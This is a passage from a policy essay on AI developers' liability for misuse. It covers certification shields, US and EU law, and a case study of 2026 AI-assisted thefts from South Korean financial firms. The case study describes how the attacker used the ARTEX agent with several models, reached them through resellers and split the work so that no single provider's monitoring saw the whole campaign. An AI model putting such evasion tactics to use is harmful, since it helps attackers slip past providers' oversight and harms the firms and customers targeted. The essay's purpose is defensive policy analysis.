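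The commission therefore has to find weak certifiers before a disaster exposes them, which requires much of the expertise that Ball doubts government will have. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that most of the industry uses. Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent, because the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the highest ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

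Even a strict certifier can't foresee every useful precaution. Suppose a company meets the certifier's standard but could prevent another $20 million of harm by spending $5 million more on monitoring. It would spend the money if it had to pay for the harm, but if certification removes its liability, it has little financial reason to do so apart from its reputation. Sarel similarly argues that under any rule where compliance removes liability, companies that could cheaply do more will "only just comply".

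One of the softer versions Ball suggests would end protection from liability for incidents above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Developers would remain liable for the worst harms, but those are the harms they are least able to pay for. This version would also block lawsuits over smaller incidents, the only cases where Weil's punitive damages could work.

Another version would presume that a certified company had been careful but let the victim prove otherwise. The hospital could then win by showing that the company had ignored a danger its certifier missed. That seems the better compromise, because certification would still protect a careful company from most weak claims. Under a full shield, the hospital would need another source of compensation, perhaps a fund financed by certified companies. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines in a similar way,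 and Ball reports that about 85% of that programme's money reaches the injured.

### Bills in Congress and new rules in Europe

Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. Congress had not passed a general law on developers' liability for misuse, though several politicians wanted one. Senators negotiating an AI bill in September wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

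A bill from two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would go further by making the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal penalties could influence the managers of a start-up that couldn't pay damages, but they might also frighten managers into refusing legitimate security work.

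On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Democrats, Trahan's party, won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills that cover company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them.

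State laws on AI mostly address problems other than misuse. Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between the developers and users of automated decision systems, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* explains that this applies only to discrimination claims. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make developers liable when an AI system does wrong and its user is innocent, so it wouldn't help the victims of a deliberate attack. For now, misuse cases depend mainly on general tort law, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may produce an important ruling before Congress acts.

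The European Union considered a directive on AI liability that would have let courts presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused the harm. Sarel expected this to encourage companies to keep records, which they might need to defend themselves. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect contributed to the harm, the manufacturer owes the victim no less because a criminal also contributed. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, presume that its product was defective. But only individuals can claim compensation. A patient injured when a hospital's systems failed might be able to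 sue the AI developer, if a court agreed that weak safeguards against misuse were a defect, but the hospital would have to rely on other law.

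## The South Korean bank thefts and freely downloadable tools

Suing an AI developer makes sense only if the attacker got help from a company within a court's jurisdiction. In autumn 2026, somebody broke into South Korean financial firms using a free hacking tool and AI models from several companies. The attacker probably accessed at least one of the models through a reseller.

### One attacker, several models

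The tool, ARTEX, automates penetration testing, in which a security team, with permission, attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A Chinese engineer published it in 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so users connect it to one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to the thefts in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The campaign ran from late September to early October, according to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). The attacker mainly connected ARTEX to a DeepSeek model. He also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran some of its sessions on two other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

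Finding Claude Code on his server therefore doesn't prove that a Claude model helped with the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that BleepingComputer, a news site that covered CrowdStrike's findings, did not report which model ran his remaining sessions. CrowdStrike does list Claude among the models he used. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), CrowdStrike says he asked Claude where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

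It is unclear how many firms he hit. By 14 October, the authorities suspected AI agents in attacks on 16 firms that had exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. By 5 November, the country's financial regulator had counted leaks at 37 firms, with more than 470,000 records exposed and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen from the firms themselves. But this total covers every leak in the sector since 30 September, whoever caused it, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). Park also lists names and national registration numbers among the leaked data, while the regulator said in November that neither had leaked.

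CrowdStrike found its suspect because he had been careless. It traced the attacks to one internet address, where he had left files open to anyone. One file contained the address of a second server, which held the histories of his Claude Code sessions. In one session he had asked for a security researcher's CV and supplied an age, an education and a home city in the Chinese province of Guangdong. CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, which would make him 26, but Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, notes that the company can't confirm this. A man who answered the phone number CrowdStrike published said he knew nothing about the matter.

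### Whether the usual controls would have worked

An identity check at the model's developer probably wouldn't have stopped him. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so if he was there and used a Claude model, he had already got around one restriction. CrowdStrike thinks he reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so DeepSeek might have verified only the reseller. The reseller could have checked him too, but he may well have had a valid identity card, and verifying his name would then mainly have saved investigators time. If the CV was accurate, he might even have looked like a legitimate security researcher.

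Monitoring had a better chance, because his requests left much less doubt about his purpose than most. The list of targets and the question about selling data would have made it clear to a reviewer. But the campaign ended within weeks, and he divided the work among several models, so each company may have seen only part of it. If DeepSeek had noticed and cut off the reseller, the reseller's other customers would also have lost access, and he could have looked for another reseller. The logs he kept himself exposed him, but investigators would have needed the companies' logs to expose a more careful attacker.

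Prosecutors first need to know who the attacker is. South Korean financial firms have reported 18 suspected attacks from abroad since 2024, and the attackers remain unidentified in 16 of them, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). In the other two, the firms know the name of a ransomware group, but making an arrest would take much more than that. Even if courts convicted half of the identified attackers, the chance of conviction would be about 6%. In the earlier example, the threat of prison deterred the extortionist only when that chance was above 16%.

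*韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026) reported that this attacker also routed his traffic through ten or more countries. If he is a Chinese citizen in China, Chinese law bars his extradition, so a trial would depend on the Chinese authorities. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposes hacking but the ministry was not familiar with the case.

A bank would have trouble finding a suitable defendant to sue. The attacker probably couldn't pay for the damage. ARTEX's developer may not have much money either, and he gave the tool away, told users not to test it on live systems, and denies responsibility for illegal use. The model companies are better able to pay, but a bank would have to prove which model contributed to which break-in, and each company could argue that another model would have done the same work.

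The financial firms are the defendants that can pay damages and that a Korean court can easily reach. Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team behind the investigation, said that AI had supplied all the skills the attacker lacked, but that the attack succeeded because the systems were badly protected. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that several firms were breached through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers, not through their core banking systems. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the regulator also found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed by 8 October. If a firm could have closed such a gap cheaply, making it compensate its customers for the leak puts the cost on a party that can prevent the next one.

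### How displacement reduces the value of a check

Even if every company whose models he used had recognised the attacker and refused him, he could have downloaded an open-weight model, connected it to ARTEX and carried on, with no provider to check his identity or read his requests. The North Korean hacking group Kimsuky already runs language models on its own machines, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026).

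Displacement of this kind reduces the benefit of any control that works by refusing service. Let *r* be the share of blocked offenders who find an equally good tool elsewhere. The benefit shrinks by the factor (1 − *r*), so the earlier condition for screening becomes

*m* × *s* × *H* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*) > *c* + *q* × *v*

In the original example, screening had a benefit of $5 a user and a cost of $4, so it stops being worthwhile once more than 20% of the blocked offenders find a substitute. If each offender would do $1 billion of harm, the benefit before displacement is $5,000 a user, and screening remains worthwhile until that share exceeds 99.9%.

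Honest users can switch too, which makes wrongful exclusions less costly. If half of them found an equally good tool, the cost in the first example would fall from $4 to $3, and screening would be worthwhile up to an *r* of 40%. Some offenders will settle for a worse tool and do less damage, so counting only those who find an equal one slightly understates the damage that remains possible after switching.

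### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The value of *r* depends on what the offender needs and on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. In 2024, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of roughly a year. Both estimates are for general ability, and the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter.

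To see how the gap affects *r*, suppose that half of blocked offenders need nothing beyond what the best closed models could do a year ago. The other half need more recent advances, spread evenly over the past year's progress. Suppose also that every closed provider blocks all these offenders, so only an open-weight model can replace what they lost. Screening again costs $4 a user.

| Open-weight models trail by | *r* | Benefit per user if each offender would do $1 million of harm | Benefit per user if each would do $10 million |
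|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| 3 months | 88% | $0.63 | $6.25 |
| 6 months | 75% | $1.25 | $12.50 |
| 12 months | 50% | $2.50 | $25 |

With a three-month gap, screening prevents only an eighth of the harm it otherwise would. That is too little to justify checking every user to prevent ordinary crime, but it may be enough when offenders could do much more damage.

The Korean attacker seems to belong to the half who don't need the newest models. His main model, DeepSeek v4.1-flash, was not among the most capable, but it was good enough because the systems he attacked were weak. Better security at the banks would have made his tools less useful, and he might have needed a model that only a few companies offer. Better security therefore lowers *r* and makes screening more valuable.

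### Futile gates or a few useful months

One reading of the Korean case is that identity checks and refusals are futile while free tools exist. These safeguards burden honest users while attackers use other tools, and they can leave defenders worse equipped, as Hugging Face found during the July attack.

On the other reading, a gate is valuable because it delays attackers. If a new closed model can find flaws that no open-weight model can, defenders have time to repair those flaws before open-weight models catch up. The share they repair in time depends on how fast they work. If each flaw has the same chance of being repaired every month, the formula used earlier for stored logs gives that share.

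| Average time to repair a flaw | 3-month gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 3 months | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 12 months | 22% | 39% | 63% |

An organisation that repairs flaws within a month gets nearly the full benefit of even a short delay, while one that takes a year gets little. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest that many organisations are closer to the second case. Giving defenders access before the public release gives them more time to make repairs, as does preventing rivals from covertly copying closed models.

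The first reading is more convincing for attacks like the Korean one. The tools the attacker needed were already freely available, so refusing him access would probably have delayed him by only a few hours. The case for screening users beforehand is stronger for abilities that only the newest models have, provided that someone uses the delay to fix vulnerabilities. This is another reason to reserve strict checks for the most advanced capabilities.

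Delay is less useful when defenders have nothing to repair. They can fix faulty software before attackers learn to exploit it, but they have no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a new virus. A few months' delay still postpones the danger and gives defenders some time to prepare tests or vaccines, but the danger remains once open-weight models catch up.

### When no company stands between user and model

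Once people can run a capable model themselves, protecting the targets becomes more important, because a repaired system resists attackers whichever model they use. After the thefts, the Korean regulator said it would check security at 580 financial firms by the end of November and hold chief executives accountable for serious failures. If a thorough check cost $100,000 per firm, the total would be $58 million, while checking the identities of 100 million AI users would cost almost $1.9 billion, by the earlier estimate. This comparison favors the bank inspections, since they don't protect hospitals or power companies, but the regulator has only a few hundred firms to inspect and already knows where they are.

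Defenders can also use AI. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, Korean authorities are considering relaxing the rules that keep financial firms' internal networks separate from outside ones, so that banks can use AI for defence. That might make attacks easier to spot, but it would also open new connections that the banks would have to protect. 오 (2026), in *[해킹 도미노] ② 10월 해킹 대란이 남긴 질문…왜 잇따라 뚫렸나*, reported that the government is also strengthening joint monitoring. When one person attacks many firms with the same tool, a quick warning from the first victim can protect the others.

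Police work doesn't depend on an AI company either, though it is slow and labour-intensive. According to *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화* (서, 2026), the Korean police expanded their team from 28 to 43 people within days and were working with other countries to block the attacker's servers. Investigators can also pursue the services and buyers an attacker relies on. This attacker needed somewhere to run his software and somebody to buy the data, and he was asking about sales groups on the messaging service Telegram. Companies that rent out servers, host such groups or exchange cryptocurrency can still act as gatekeepers, even if no AI company can. Closing the markets for stolen data would also make the crime less profitable.

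Governments and developers can also control what gets released. ARTEX's developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). But *한국 금융권 해킹에 악용된 '아르텍스'···개발자, 공개·업데이트 중단* (한, 2026) pointed out that copies already downloaded still work. On the day of the withdrawal, *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* (김 and 최, 2026) reported that observers had found hundreds of servers worldwide running ARTEX. Many of these servers may belong to legitimate testers, and nobody can shut down the rest without shutting down theirs too.

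A developer therefore has to decide whether to make a model downloadable before publishing it. It can give defenders the model first. It can also test what the model would let a malicious user do and, if the results are bad enough, keep the model on its own servers, where it can still monitor use and withdraw access. Safeguards trained into a downloadable model protect less well, because users can retrain the model to remove them.

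Holding a model back also deprives small firms, universities and defenders in poorer countries of a tool they could have afforded and adapted, and makes them more dependent on companies that may refuse to serve them. One developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model a month later. Release controls work best when the few developers able to build such a model all follow them, which would require cooperation between the United States and China.
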